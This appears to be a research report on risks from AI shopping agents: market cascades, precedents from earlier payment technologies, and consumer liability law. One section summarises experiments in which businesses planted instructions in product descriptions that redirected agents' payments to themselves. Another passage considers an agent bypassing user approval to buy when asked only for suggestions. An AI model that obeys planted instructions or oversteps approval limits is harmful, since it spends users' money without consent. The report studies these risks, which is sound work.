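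Shopping agents place orders far more slowly than Knight traded. Knight made about 89,000 trades a minute, almost as many as the 92,000 agent orders that Stripe's figures imply for the whole Black Friday weekend of 2026. At its pace that weekend, Muse would place about 360 orders in 45 minutes. If agents reach 1% of US online orders in Cyber Week 2027 and one agent still places half of those, that agent would place about 500,000 orders a day. A fault in every order would then take almost five hours to reach 100,000 customers if nobody had to approve purchases, or about 16 hours if users had to approve each one and missed 30% of the mistakes.

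A shop also has time to undo an order because warehouses take hours to pack a parcel. If the shop spots a strange surge, it can cancel the orders before they ship. If it has not yet collected payment, the customer loses no money and the order would not count toward a mass-loss event. Digital goods and gift cards leave much less time because the shop delivers them immediately.

Feedback through price is even weaker. On an exchange, every large sale lowers the price, and the lower price can force others to sell. A shop usually keeps its posted price for hours or days, however many people buy. If the price does rise, an agent with a spending limit buys less. Most standing orders dampen price swings, because the agent buys when something becomes cheap and waits when it becomes expensive.

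If many shopping agents had standing orders to buy when stock was running low, each purchase would reduce the stock and trigger more orders, just as each sale in the 2010 flash crash lowered prices and triggered more stop-loss orders. People also hoard when they see empty shelves, but they have to notice them first, while an agent could check stock every few minutes. A provider that offered such rules for medicines, nappies or baby formula would be creating the closest retail equivalent of a stop-loss order.

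Best-seller badges can create another loop. If a shop gives a badge to its top product and agents prefer products with badges, their purchases help that product keep the badge. Based on the badge effects Allouah and colleagues measured in ACES, agents making 1% of a category's purchases would bring the product an extra 0.1% to 0.33% of the category's sales. The loop also stops there, because a product can't earn the same badge twice.

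Market makers in 2010 could leave at any moment, and the next price might be a penny. For shopping agents, the equivalent is a shop running out of stock. A fault cannot make agents buy more than the shop has, so the usual result is an empty shelf instead of a wild price. But on a marketplace with many sellers, the cheap offers go first, and the remaining ones may be absurdly expensive, much like stub quotes. An agent with a price limit would ignore them, but one told only to get the item today might not.

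In late 2026, shoppers normally approve each purchase, so they can stop a bad one. If that approval disappears, the remaining limits apply to each user separately. Knight's checks had a similar weakness because they applied to individual orders. A fault that bought one unwanted $50 item for each of a million people would cost $50 million without exceeding anyone's daily limit. The SEC's rule suggests that the wallet or agent provider could also limit total spending across users, and halt automatically if orders for one product, or repeated orders from the same customers, rose far above normal.

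### A $23 million book about flies

Online shops have produced at least one runaway price without any AI. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were offering new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook by Peter Lawrence, for more than a million dollars each. Over the following days the higher price rose above $23 million.

Each seller apparently used a program that set its price from the other's. The first charged 0.9983 times its rival's price, to be slightly cheaper. The second charged 1.270589 times the first seller's price. Eisen guessed that the second seller didn't own a copy and planned to buy one from the first if an order came in, so it needed a margin. After both had updated, the price had changed by a factor of:

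0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.268

Prices therefore rose about 27% a round and doubled roughly every three rounds. A book that started at $100 would pass $23 million after 52 rounds, or less than two months at one round a day. Even a small markup by the second seller would have made the price rise forever, as long as the multiplier was above about 1.0017 (1 ÷ 0.9983). Below that, the price would have fallen toward zero.

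Neither program was faulty on its own, which makes the case similar to 2007. But in 2007 every step of the loop was a real trade that lost somebody money. The book's price could rise without a single sale, and the rise protected buyers. After seven rounds, a copy that started at $100 would have been too expensive for an agent with a $500 limit. The case would also not meet the test for a market-wide incident, which requires agents' purchases to cause the price rise.

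Sellers' algorithms are more likely to harm shoppers by keeping prices moderately high for a long time. Hadfield and Koh review experiments in which independent pricing programs learned to charge more than competition would allow, without being told to collude. They also cite evidence of such pricing at German petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. One explanation is that the programs don't experiment enough to find that a lower price would be more profitable. A buyer's agent that compares many shops could weaken such collusion, unless it also stops searching too early.

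### Tickets, flights, deposits and crypto

The comparison with trading is closer where prices respond quickly to demand or where nobody can reverse a purchase.

| Market | Do purchases move the price quickly? | Can someone undo a purchase? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shop goods | Rarely | Usually, before shipping |
| Event tickets | Yes, on resale sites and where sellers adjust prices to demand | Rarely |
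| Flights and hotels | Yes | Depends on the fare or rate |
| Limited-edition goods | Yes, on resale sites | Usually, before shipping |
| Bank deposits | No, but withdrawals weaken the bank | Rarely, once the money has moved |
| Crypto payments | Yes, if agents buy the token itself | Only if the recipient agrees |

Tickets for a popular concert go on sale at a set time, so thousands of standing orders can execute within the same second. The supply is small and fixed. If 50,000 of the roughly 2.5 million people who used Muse on a typical day in October wanted the same concert, they could fill a stadium. The concert would probably have sold out anyway, and the agents would mainly have changed who got the tickets. Agents could do more harm on resale sites, where each purchase removes the cheapest remaining seat and the next buyer pays more.

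Airlines and hotels use software that raises prices as seats and rooms sell. This resembles the feedback in the 2010 crash, except that a higher fare normally discourages buyers. The danger comes from agents that follow a rule to book before prices rise further, because rising fares would prompt them to buy. After a storm cancels hundreds of flights, many agents might rebook their users onto the same few alternatives, and each booking would raise the fare for the next user. Travellers already compete in this way, but agents would do it within minutes. A 20% fare rise across a whole route for a day would be large enough to matter here, unlike the filling of a single flight.

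An agent that moves savings between banks comes closest to the trading cases. Suppose a bank has $10 billion in deposits, and 100,000 of its customers, with $20,000 each, tell the same agent to keep their money wherever it is safest. If the agent reads one alarming article and moves all their money, the bank loses a fifth of its deposits in an afternoon. It might have to sell assets at a loss to pay them, which would justify the alarm. Depositors withdrew about $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day in March 2023 without AI agents. Insurance would protect most small savers. Even a severe run would not count as delegated spending, because moving a deposit isn't a purchase.

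Crypto payments lack the delay that protects shoppers. A transfer becomes final within seconds or minutes, and no bank can reverse it. If agents used crypto to buy ordinary goods, a fault would be harder to undo but would not spread through prices. If they bought the tokens themselves, the market would have all five ingredients, since many crypto exchanges have no circuit breaker.

### Markets where both sides are agents

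Sellers may also let agents answer questions and make offers, which would make shops more like electronic exchanges. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft, tested this in a simulated market. In the larger version, 100 agents shopped for customers and 300 represented businesses, which were Mexican restaurants in one set of tests and building contractors in another.

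Each customer wanted one to three items, such as a plate of flautas, and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent could search, question businesses, receive offers and pay. The researchers scored each purchase as its value to the customer minus the price. They set the value at twice the average price of the items, or zero if any item or feature was missing, so a complete purchase at the average price scored above zero.

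Agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when they were given the three best-matching businesses, but did worse when they had to search for themselves. When the first page of results grew from three businesses to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

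The agents also tended to accept whichever offer arrived first. Depending on the model and the type of business, they took the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and rarely took the third. GPT-4.1, the least biased model, chose the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time. A business could therefore gain more from replying faster than from lowering its price, much as traders on electronic exchanges gain from being faster than their rivals.

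This bias could make a pricing fault spread faster. If the fastest seller's software quoted the wrong terms, most agents would accept before a correct offer arrived. A fake shop would have the same advantage, since it can answer instantly without checking stock. But the bias seems easy to reduce by having the marketplace hold all offers for a minute and deliver them together. Stock exchanges use the same principle when they reopen with an auction after a trading pause.

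Bansal and colleagues also let businesses cheat. Some invented awards or reviews, some warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants, and others planted instructions in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. With GPT-4o and two small open models, planted instructions often redirected every payment to the cheating business. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most tactics, but under the strongest planted instructions the cheating restaurant received an average of 1.6 of three possible payments. One weaker model, Qwen3-14b, sometimes bought far too much for no clear reason.

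All these models were at least a year old by December 2026, and newer ones probably search and resist manipulation better. The experiment also could not have produced a crash, because its businesses did not run out of stock or raise prices as demand grew, and no agent learned from earlier rounds. Still, agents might share the mistakes seen in the experiment, and the trading cases show how a market can amplify shared mistakes.

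*Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) adds learning in a mathematical model. Customers arrive one after another, check whether a business suits them, and leave information for later customers. Cheaper checks always help in the long run. More thorough checks can do harm if the platform records only that a business failed and not why. If a caterer loses one customer because of a date and another because of a nut allergy, later agents see two failures and may stop considering the caterer, even for customers it would have suited. Good businesses can disappear from a market this way, but it would happen gradually, with no single event to report.

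Experiments on negotiation suggest gradual losses as well. Hadfield and Koh cite one in which some agents got much better deals than others, so people with weaker agents may regularly pay more. They also warn that owners could program their agents to be stubborn to gain an advantage, and that two stubborn agents could then fail to agree on a sale that would have benefited both sides. Alavi and Nozari's headphone experiment showed how a seller could learn a buyer's price limit from the conversation. In all three cases, customers would lose some of the benefit of a trade, but they would either get what they agreed to buy at a price they accepted or buy nothing.

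### How large a share agents would need

In ordinary retail, a market-wide incident would most likely be an empty shelf. Suppose shops hold four weeks' stock of a product and reorder at their usual rate. To exhaust the stock within a week, agents would have to add four times the product's normal weekly sales. The share of all purchases in the category that agents would need is:

agents' share = weeks of stock × product's share of the category ÷ share of agents' purchases that switch to it

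In the ACES experiments, one update to Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted a quarter of its choices in a category. The table shows the effect the same shift would have in an agent that, like Muse, places half of all agents' orders. For comparison, it also shows the effect of a fault that makes that agent buy only one product in the category.

| Product's share of its category | Agents' share needed if a quarter of that agent's purchases switch | Agents' share needed if all of them switch |
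|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 32% | 8% |
| 10% | Impossible | 80% |

If agents place one order in 6,150, even a switch by all of them to one product would exhaust its stock only if it had no more than about 0.002% of its category's sales. At a 1% share, the central guess for Cyber Monday 2027, an ordinary update could lead agents to buy all the stock of a niche product. They couldn't do this to a leading brand at any share they could reach within a few years. Amazon's block on agents offers some further protection. If Amazon sells more than half of a product and agents can't buy there, their orders alone can't exhaust it at sellers that together make half of its national sales.

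The formula assumes that agents buy as much as usual and only change what they buy. A fault that made them buy things nobody wanted could increase demand for a product far more. If agents had bought the same unwanted item for 4% of Muse's daily users in October, they would have bought 100,000 in a day, enough to exhaust the stock of many products even though agents placed a tiny share of orders. This could happen only if users approved the purchases or the agent no longer needed approval. It would probably meet the threshold for a mass-loss event first.

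Agents would need a larger share of purchases to trigger a price rise in travel. If an airline raised fares by 20% once bookings on a route ran 50% above normal, agents that usually made a tenth of bookings would have to make six times as many to trigger the increase. Agents that usually made a quarter would have to make three times as many. A storm could cause such a surge, but it would also send human travellers to the same flights, so blaming agents for the fare rise would require airline records showing that they made most of the extra bookings.

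Agents could buy out a limited release even if they handled only a tiny share of all shopping, because people who want a scarce item have the strongest reason to use one. If a shop released 20,000 pairs of trainers, standing orders from 0.2% of the more than 10 million people who had set up Muse by October would buy them all. This is the most plausible first market-wide incident, and it could happen as soon as a popular agent buys without asking for approval each time. It is also the least harmful, since the trainers would probably have sold out the same day anyway and the buyers would have wanted them.

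An across-the-board collapse or spike in retail prices, like the stock market's in May 2010, is implausible at any share of purchases agents could reach in the next few years. It would require shops to reprice within seconds and agents to buy more as prices rose. A shortage of one essential product, such as baby formula, is a more realistic danger. Standing orders to buy when stock runs low could turn a local shortage into a national one. If agents made 10% of purchases and bought six weeks' supply in one week, they would raise that week's demand by half. If shops held two weeks' stock, the extra buying would use up only a quarter of it. To empty the shelves, agents would have to keep buying at that pace for four weeks, or worried parents would have to stockpile too.

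## How earlier payment technologies produced mass losses

The trading crashes mostly hurt investors and brokers. Large numbers of consumers have lost money when a new technology let payments leave their accounts with less effort or attention than before. Such technologies form a reference class, a group of past cases similar enough to a new one to supply a base rate. The class used here includes mobile in-app purchases, the video game Fortnite and the payment network Zelle, all of which led to official action over consumers' losses. It also includes voice ordering and contactless cards, which raised fears of similar losses that never happened.

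### Children's purchases in mobile games

Apple introduced in-app purchases in June 2009. At first only paid apps could offer them (*The economics of In-App Purchase*, 2009), but in October Apple extended them to free apps (The Register, *Apple decrees free iPhone apps can sell stuff*, 2009). A child could then download a free game and spend real money in it through a parent's account.

By December 2010, parents were publicly complaining about their children's in-app purchases. *Kids go on expensive buying sprees in iPhone games* (Svensson, 2010) described a four-year-old who spent $66.88 on "Smurfberries" in The Smurfs' Village, which had become the top-earning iPhone app within a month of its release. Apple normally asked for the account password before a purchase, but not if the owner had entered it for any reason in the previous 15 minutes. One father waited out the 15 minutes before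 handing over his iPod, and his five-year-old still spent $140.

Early in 2011, the national press covered an eight-year-old's $1,400 bill, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, said it would look into it, as Consumerist reported. Apple had received at least tens of thousands of complaints, starting as early as March 2011, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Apple Agrees to Refund at Least $32.5 Million to Settle FTC Complaint* (2014). Apple settled with the FTC in January 2014. The FTC objected that parents who entered a password thought they were approving one purchase, when they were also letting the child make unlimited purchases for the next 15 minutes.

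Google started charging for in-app purchases in March 2011 and at first required no password, according to Inside Privacy's *Google to Refund Consumers at Least $19 Million to Settle FTC Complaint*. In 2012 it added a pop-up that asked for a password without describing the charge, and entering the password allowed further purchases without one for 30 minutes. The FTC (2014) alleged that Google employees called the problem "family fraud" and that the company sent parents who wanted refunds to the app's developer first. Link now similarly refers complaints about an agent's choices to the agent's provider.

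When Amazon introduced in-app charges in November 2011, it required no password. By December its employees were writing that this was "clearly causing problems for a large percentage of our customers", according to the lawsuit the FTC (2014) filed in July 2014. In March 2012 Amazon began to require a password for charges over $20, but children could still make any number of smaller charges without one. It didn't obtain informed consent for all charges until June 2014, and then only on newer devices. A shopping agent that asked for approval only above $20 could likewise make any number of smaller purchases without approval.

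In April 2016, a judge found Amazon liable for unauthorised in-app purchases made by children. Fortune (2016) reported that these charges were estimated at $86 million, and that in November the judge ordered a year-long claims process instead of the $26.5 million lump sum the FTC wanted. Parents could claim refunds in 2017, when more than $70 million of charges were eligible, according to THE Journal's *Amazon to Refund $70 Million for In-App Purchases Made by Kids* (2017).

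Refund claims are a poor guide to the number of victims. Before its settlement, Apple emailed 28 million customers to offer refunds and received 37,000 claims, or about one for every 760 customers, according to AFP (2014). Most recipients probably had nothing to claim, but some parents must have ignored the email or never noticed a 99-cent charge.

### One wrong button in Fortnite

Fortnite, a free game that Epic Games released in 2017, sells costumes and dance moves. The FTC alleged that the game's buttons were arranged so confusingly that players could buy something by accident while waking the game from sleep mode or previewing an item. Until 2018, children could also buy the game's currency without any action by the cardholder.

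Epic received more than a million complaints from users. According to the FTC, the company made the cancel and refund features harder to find and locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card companies. Locking accounts discouraged disputes that would have alerted banks to the problem.

In December 2022 Epic agreed to pay $245 million for refunds. The FTC (2025) sent 629,344 payments in December 2024 and 969,173 in June 2025, which totaled nearly $200 million and averaged about $124 each. The first payments arrived two years after the settlement and more than seven years after Fortnite's release.

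Unwanted charges in Fortnite are the closest precedent for losses that build up slowly through shopping agents. Nothing crashed, each charge was small, and players could easily assume they had pressed the wrong button. A subscription that an agent keeps renewing would be just as easy to overlook.

### Scams on Zelle

Zelle lets customers of American banks send money to anyone's phone number or email address, and the banks treat a transfer as final once it is sent. Early Warning Services, a company owned by seven large banks, launched it in June 2017. Ten months later, The New York Times' *Zelle, the banks' answer to Venmo, proves vulnerable to fraud* (2018) described how thieves were using it. They broke into accounts and sent themselves money, or tricked customers into sending it, for instance by posing as the customer's bank.

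Payments that victims were tricked into making resemble a bad purchase that a user has approved on an agent's screen, because the victim authorised each one based on false information. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, sued Zelle's operator, Early Warning Services, and three of its owners. Its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2024) alleges that Zelle's rules did not require banks to show a sender the recipient's name until September 2018, and then required only a first name. It also alleges that the company did not set up a formal fraud monitoring programme until April 2021, almost four years after Zelle's launch.

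The CFPB alleged that 210,000 Bank of America customers had complained of losing more than $290 million through Zelle, 420,000 Chase customers more than $360 million and 280,000 Wells Fargo customers more than $220 million. In total, 910,000 people reported losing more than $870 million, or about $960 each. Fortune (2024) reported Bank of America's reply that more than 99.95% of transactions go through without issue. These claims could both be true, because Zelle carried 1.7 billion transactions in the first half of 2024, and even a failure rate of 0.05% would mean 850,000 bad transactions in those six months.

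In 2023 the three banks reimbursed customers for only 38% of the transactions they reported as unauthorised and 12% of those they reported as scams, according to *The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations Releases New Staff Report on Zelle*, from Senator Blumenthal's office. Zelle widened its refund policy in June 2023, and victims got back $18.3 million under the new rules over the next six months.

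The CFPB sued in December 2024, after an investigation that began in 2021. In March 2025, under a new administration that had halted most of the agency's work, it dropped the case with prejudice, so it cannot bring the same claims again. New York's attorney general then filed a separate suit alleging that thieves stole more than $1 billion and that Zelle waited until 2023 to adopt basic safeguards it had proposed four years earlier. In July 2026 a judge let most of that case proceed. Consumer Finance Monitor's *New York Court Refuses to Dismiss Attorney General's Sweeping Fraud Case* (2026) stresses that the judge did not decide whether the allegations were true. No court has ruled on who was at fault, more than nine years after Zelle launched. Zelle denies the allegations and plans to appeal, according to Stempel.

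### Why voice ordering and contactless cards stayed quiet

In January 2017 a six-year-old in Texas ordered a $170 doll's house through Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. When a television presenter in San Diego repeated the child's words on air, viewers reported that their own devices had tried to order one too. A single sentence had reached many devices at once, as a planted instruction might reach many shopping agents, but it did not lead to a wave of unwanted purchases.

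Alexa asks for confirmation before placing an order, owners can require a spoken code or turn purchasing off, and Amazon offered free returns for accidental orders of physical goods. Few people bought things by voice anyway. The news site The Information reported in 2018 that only about 2% of people with Alexa devices had done so that year, a figure Amazon disputed. Low use may have limited losses as much as the safeguards did.

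Contactless cards are a better test because people use them constantly. When British banks introduced them in 2007, people worried that thieves would charge cards through pockets and that tills would charge the wrong card. The banks capped each payment at £10, raised the cap to £30 by 2019, and asked for a PIN after a run of payments. According to the trade body UK Finance, contactless fraud in Britain came to £20.6 million on £80.5 billion of spending in 2019, or less than 3p in every £100. Two years of fraud at that level would total about $50 million, but the losses came from separate thefts of cards and phones, not from a fault that hit many people together.

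Zelle's loss rate may not have been much worse. Zelle carried $806 billion in 2023 (Johnson, 2024, *Opening Statement of Ranking Member Ron Johnson*), and the three banks accounted for 73% of its activity. Even if their customers had lost the whole $870 million in that one year, rather than over about seven, the losses would have been 0.15% of the Zelle payments that passed through those banks. Outcomes for individual victims differed more. A thief with a contactless card could take £30 at a time, and the bank usually refunded it, while the average Zelle victim lost nearly $1,000 and often got nothing back. The average agent-completed order, at $218, falls between the two amounts.

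### Fourteen months to complaints, almost three years more to action

In the table, official action means a lawsuit or settlement by a federal agency over consumers' losses.

| Technology | Launch | First wave of complaints | Official action | Launch to complaints | Complaints to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple in-app purchases | June 2009 | December 2010 | January 2014 | 18 months | 37 months |
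| Google in-app purchases | March 2011 | By late 2012 | September 2014 | Up to 21 months | At least 21 months |
| Amazon in-app purchases | November 2011 | December 2011 | July 2014 | 1 month | 31 months |
| Fortnite | July 2017 | Date not published | December 2022 | Unknown | Unknown (65 months from launch) |
| Zelle | June 2017 | April 2018 | December 2024 | 10 months | 80 months |
| Alexa voice ordering | Mid-2010s | No large wave | None | – | – |
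| Contactless cards in Britain | 2007 | No large wave | None | – | – |

If the limits on Google's lags are treated as the lags themselves, the median is 14 months from launch to complaints and 34 months from complaints to official action. There are only four cases, and the lags depend on which dates are used. Apple's lag from launch to complaints is 18 months counted from the introduction of in-app purchases, but about one month counted from the release of The Smurfs' Village. Zelle's lag from complaints to action would fall from 80 months to about three years if the start of the CFPB's investigation counted as official action.

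Three of the five technologies led to large losses, counting the three app stores as one because they sold similar games with a similar flaw. That 60% is too high as a base rate because disasters are easier to remember than payment methods that caused no trouble. Adding five of those methods to the list would halve the rate to 30%. A fair starting estimate is a 30% to 60% chance that a widely used technology of this kind will eventually cause large losses.

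These losses built up slowly. If the Zelle losses had been spread evenly over seven years, about 11,000 people would have lost a total of $10 million each month, which is in the early-warning tier but far below a mass-loss event. Fortnite's refunds averaged about 25,000 people a month from July 2017 to September 2022, so a month would have had to be about four times as bad as average to reach 100,000. Both cases would pass the slow-accumulation threshold over 24 months, although it is doubtful that a single shared fault caused the Zelle losses, because many independent thieves were involved. Amazon would also pass it, at about $67 million, if most of the $86 million came before its June 2014 change.

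None of the five technologies, therefore, clearly produced a mass-loss event within 30 days. This is weak evidence against such an event with AI agents, because even if each technology had a 20% chance of producing one, there would be about a one-third chance that none of the five did.

Even the slow cases would probably not have settled a forecasting question under the rules used here, which allow two years for evidence to arrive after the threshold is passed. If Amazon's unauthorised charges accrued at a steady pace, they passed $50 million around May 2013, almost three years before the court ruled. Epic's settlement came at least four years after Fortnite's charges probably passed the threshold. There have been allegations about Zelle but no finding. A question about shopping agents could likewise resolve as "no" even if hundreds of thousands of people were losing money.

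### Applying the lags to shopping agents

If the median lags hold after Muse's launch in September 2026, the first wave of complaints would come in November 2027 and official action in September 2030. Based on the shortest and longest lags in the table, the complaints could come between October 2026 and June 2028.

September 2026 may be the wrong starting point, though. At first, Amazon and Google charged cards without asking for approval, whereas Muse asks its users to approve each purchase. If the comparable starting point is when a popular agent begins buying without approval, most users had not reached it by early December 2026, and all these dates would move later.

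Muse has gained users quickly, but agents still spend little. They spent $20 million through Stripe over the Black Friday weekend, while Zelle moved $75 billion in 2017. Complaints follow spending, and the Smurfs case suggests that they can do so within weeks once a product becomes popular.

The slow losses from earlier payment technologies are a less reliable guide to agents, which could cause losses faster. A child had to play a game before running up a bill, and a Zelle thief had to deceive victims one by one. A faulty update could affect all of an agent's customers on the same day, so a sudden mass loss is more plausible for agents than its absence from the earlier cases suggests.

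Agents keep fuller logs, which should help a provider find a fault and count the people it affected. But much of the delay in the earlier cases came after the companies knew about the problem. Amazon's employees described it within a month, and the company took another 30 months to fix it. Logs could shorten that delay by giving regulators and courts better proof of what each user had approved, provided that somebody demands them. For losses in the United States, state attorneys general may have to do so, because the CFPB has since cut back its enforcement.

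## Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing

Someone whose agent buys the wrong shirt has five options that are quicker than a refund arriving years after a regulator's lawsuit. They can cancel the order, return the shirt, dispute the card payment, claim reimbursement from the bank, or claim under a payment company's guarantee. Cancelling and returning can work no matter who made the mistake. Whether a card dispute or bank claim succeeds depends on why the order was wrong, and in the United States both will usually fail if the shop delivered exactly what the agent ordered.

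### Five ways to recover $218

Suppose a user wanted a blue shirt, but the agent put a white one in the cart and the user approved the $218 total without noticing. If the user reads the order confirmation right away, the shop can often cancel the order before it ships. Airlines selling tickets in the United States must either let passengers cancel for free within 24 hours of booking or hold the fare for that long, if they book at least a week before departure. But people who use an agent to save time may not read the confirmation that day.

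Once the shirt arrives, the user can try to return it. No general federal law lets Americans send back an online order because their agent chose badly, so the refund depends on the shop's policy. If return postage costs $15, the user ends up with $203. Many shops won't take back groceries, made-to-order goods or event tickets. For ordinary goods, though, a return is the best remedy for an agent's mistake, because the shop rarely asks whose mistake it was.

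If the shop refuses, the user can ask for a chargeback, which reverses a disputed card payment. The bank that issued the card passes the dispute to the shop's bank under the card network's rules, and the shop can contest it with evidence. Accepted reasons include goods that never arrived, goods that did not match their description, and double charges. Here the shop can prove that the order was for a white shirt and that it delivered one, so it will probably win.

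The user may also have a legal right to reimbursement from the bank, but that right mainly covers payments that nobody authorised, and this user approved the total with a face scan. The remaining option is a guarantee, in which a company promises to cover agents' mistakes although the law doesn't require it to. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reported in November 2026 that American Express was the only credit card provider offering one.

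### What "unauthorised" means in US law

Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. It defines a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. If the consumer gave someone the card, code or other means of access, that person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer use it. The official commentary gives the example of a relative or co-worker who goes beyond what the consumer allowed, in which case the consumer is fully liable.

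Kiplinger compares an AI agent to someone who borrows a credit card and buys the wrong thing. The Consumer Bankers Association, whose members include the largest US banks, reads the law the same way and warns that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes, which could be costly.

The comparison isn't exact, because Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. A bank could still argue in two ways that the consumer bears the loss. It could say that the agent is only a tool, like a web browser, so the consumer made the payment. It could also say that the consumer gave access to the company that runs the agent, which is an organisation.

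Consumers have a better argument if the agent was told only to make suggestions and bypassed the approval step. They had given it no means of paying without their consent, so the purchase resembles theft more than a relative's careless spending. Purchases by a hijacked agent are harder to classify. The commentary counts a transfer as unauthorised if someone obtained the card or code through fraud, but an attacker who plants an instruction on a web page never obtains either and only causes the agent to use them.

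The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) warned in January that banks might unwittingly take on the risk of agents' mistakes, because Regulation E makes them liable for several kinds of "error". That seems right when a faulty system charges a customer twice, since an incorrect transfer is one of those errors, but not for the white shirt, where the bank sent the correct amount to the correct shop.

A consumer who reports a lost or stolen card or code within two business days of finding out pays at most $50 towards unauthorised transfers. Reporting later raises the limit to $500. A consumer who still hasn't reported an unauthorised transfer 60 days after the bank sends the statement can lose everything taken from then on. The bank has ten business days to investigate a reported error, or up to 45 days (90 for debit card purchases) if it provisionally credits the account. If the case reaches court,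 the bank has to prove that the consumer authorised the transfer.

Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, has a similar definition but treats authority more broadly. Use of a card is unauthorised only if the user lacked "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder got no benefit. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's conduct leads others to reasonably believe that somebody may use the card. Connecting a card to an agent and letting it shop looks very much like such conduct. If the use is unauthorised, the cardholder is liable for at most $50.

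Credit card users have broader rights than debit card users in other disputes. Regulation Z treats a charge as a billing error if the buyer did not accept the goods or the shop did not deliver them as agreed, but Regulation E has no such rule. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) also notes that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase.

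| What went wrong | Return to the shop | Chargeback | Reimbursement under US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong shirt, approved by the user | Usually possible | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| One order, charged twice | Nothing to return | Likely | Likely |
| Two separate orders instead of one | Usually possible | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Order placed when the user only wanted suggestions | Usually possible | Uncertain | Uncertain |
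| Fake shop that delivers nothing | Nothing to return | Likely | Likely for credit cards, unlikely for debit cards |

The time limits are a particular problem when small charges add up slowly. A cardholder must report a billing error within 60 days of the first statement that shows it. If an agent renews a $6 subscription every month and the user notices after a year, the user has lost $72 but can dispute only the last two or three charges, and only if they count as errors.

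### Cooling-off periods in Britain and the EU

Under British and EU payment laws, which come from the same directive, who bears the loss also depends on whether the payment was authorised. A payment is authorised if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank, so paying for a shirt the customer approved doesn't count as unauthorised here either. If a payment was unauthorised, the bank normally has to refund it by the end of the next business day, and customers have up to 13 months to report it.

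European shoppers have stronger rights to return what they buy. They can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, though they may have to pay the return postage. A Briton whose agent bought the white shirt can send it back without proving anything about the agent. Since June 2026, EU shops have also had to provide an online button for cancelling a purchase. The right to cancel does not cover most travel, event tickets for a set date, made-to-order goods or food that spoils quickly, so a shopper whose agent books the wrong flight can't use it.

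| Rule | US debit cards | US credit cards | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's usual share of an unauthorised payment | $50 to $500, or more after 60 days | Up to $50 | Up to £35 | Up to €50 |
| General right to return an online order without a reason | No | No | 14 days | 14 days |

The British and EU limits on customers' liability don't apply if the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A bank might argue that a customer who gave an agent their banking password was grossly negligent.

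Card users in Europe have some extra protection when they give an agent a budget. If a user authorised a payment without knowing its exact amount, and the shop charged more than the user could reasonably have expected, the user can reclaim the money within eight weeks. A user whose agent has a £500 budget and pays £400 for a £40 item might qualify, but a user whose agent buys the wrong £40 item would not.

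British credit card users can also hold the card company jointly liable if a shop breaks its contract or misrepresents an item, provided the item costs more than £100 and no more than £30,000. This helps against a fake shop, but not when an honest shop delivers what the agent ordered. Users may also lose this right if a digital wallet pays the shop with its own card, because the right depends on a link between the shop and the user's card company.

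The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* describes liability for agents' purchases as unresolved. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), from the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, identifies a deeper problem. Payment systems are designed to give the same result for the same input, and legal certainty rests partly on that predictability, but an agent given the same request twice may buy two different shirts.

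Britain's Competition and Markets Authority could act faster than the American agencies did over in-app purchases. Since April 2025 it has been able to rule that a business broke consumer law and fine the business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first going to court.

### Banks, card networks and AI companies

In September 2026, six banks, including NatWest, Bank of America and ING, published principles for agents' purchases. According to The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), the banks said the technology was advancing faster than consumer protections and that customers didn't know whom to contact if something went wrong. They also warned that agents might steer users toward payment methods with weaker protection. They want a rule requiring disclosure whenever an agent takes part in a transaction, which would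 at least let banks count disputes involving agents.

Two months later, several American banks clarified their own positions. Wells Fargo added a section on AI agents to its online banking agreement. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the section treats whatever an agent submits as authorised by the customer, "without further verification". *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (Wells Fargo, 2026) told customers that the new terms applied to anyone who kept using the bank's online services after November 24. Citibank's terms make customers responsible even if somebody hacks the agent, according to *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026).

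These terms are less sweeping than they sound. The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) notes that Wells Fargo's version makes an exception for consumer protection laws. The exception is necessary because federal law voids any contract in which a consumer gives up rights to reimbursement for electronic transfers. The terms can still discourage customers from filing claims, and they strengthen the bank's position where the law is unclear. They also apply to agents that access the bank's own online services. If Muse buys a shirt with a card number from Link, the card rules apply instead.

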